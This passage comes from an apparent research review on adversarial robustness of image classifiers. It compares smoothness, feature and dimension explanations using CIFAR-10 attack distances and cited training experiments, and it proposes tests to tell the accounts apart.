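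A low ratio also doesn't mean that the samples vary in only a few directions. If 50 directions had a variance of 5 and the other 3,022 kept the noise's variance of 1/12, the ratio would be about 200. Salvatore and colleagues' measurements suggest that robust networks do compress some directions, but the ratio alone isn't enough to establish this.

The distances are also hard to relate to attacks. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3.0 on CIFAR-10, far below the 50 in the ellipsoid model. For the classes with the lowest ratios, the measured squared distance from noise is about 600, and distances from photographs are only slightly smaller. Yet attacks within the 8/255 limit fool the most robust networks on more than a quarter of test images. Gradient ascent may overestimate the distances. An attack also only has to cause a wrong answer, and the nearest misclassified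 image can be much closer than the nearest one misclassified with 90% confidence.

### Separating smoothness from features

In a linear model, the smoothness and feature accounts describe the same change, because the weights determine both the function's slope and how much it relies on each feature. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the attack reverses the weak features, so adversarial training tends to remove their weights. This flattens the function and drops the non-robust features.

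The two changes also tend to occur together in deep networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised only the size of the gradient, but the gradients also came to look like the photographs, as they do after adversarial training. With the CURE penalty, adversarial examples for photographed house numbers began to look like the wrong digit. Both penalties evidently changed what the networks respond to.

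Some experiments favour one account over another. Nakkiran's black and white images contained no fragile features, but a network trained on them became fragile when it memorised wrong labels, which fits a geometric explanation better. Ordinary training on Ilyas and colleagues' rebuilt images produced some robustness without a penalty on the slope. This favours an explanation based on features, although the new data may also have made the network smoother. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues improved robustness significantly by training gradients to concentrate on the edges in each image, without penalising the size of the gradients. This suggests that the gradient's direction matters as well as its size, unless the training also made the gradients smaller.

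A sharper test would be to rebuild the training images from a network trained only with a smoothness penalty, then train a new network on them in the ordinary way. If the penalty works by changing features, the new network should gain some robustness, as it does when the images come from a PGD-trained network, but it should gain almost none if the penalty only flattens the function. Researchers could also add a smoothness penalty when training on images rebuilt from a PGD-trained network, which should help little if non-robust features were the whole problem. To test the dimension account separately, they would need to train networks to lower the participation ratio without an attack, adjust the threshold to each network's confidence, and evaluate the networks with AutoAttack.
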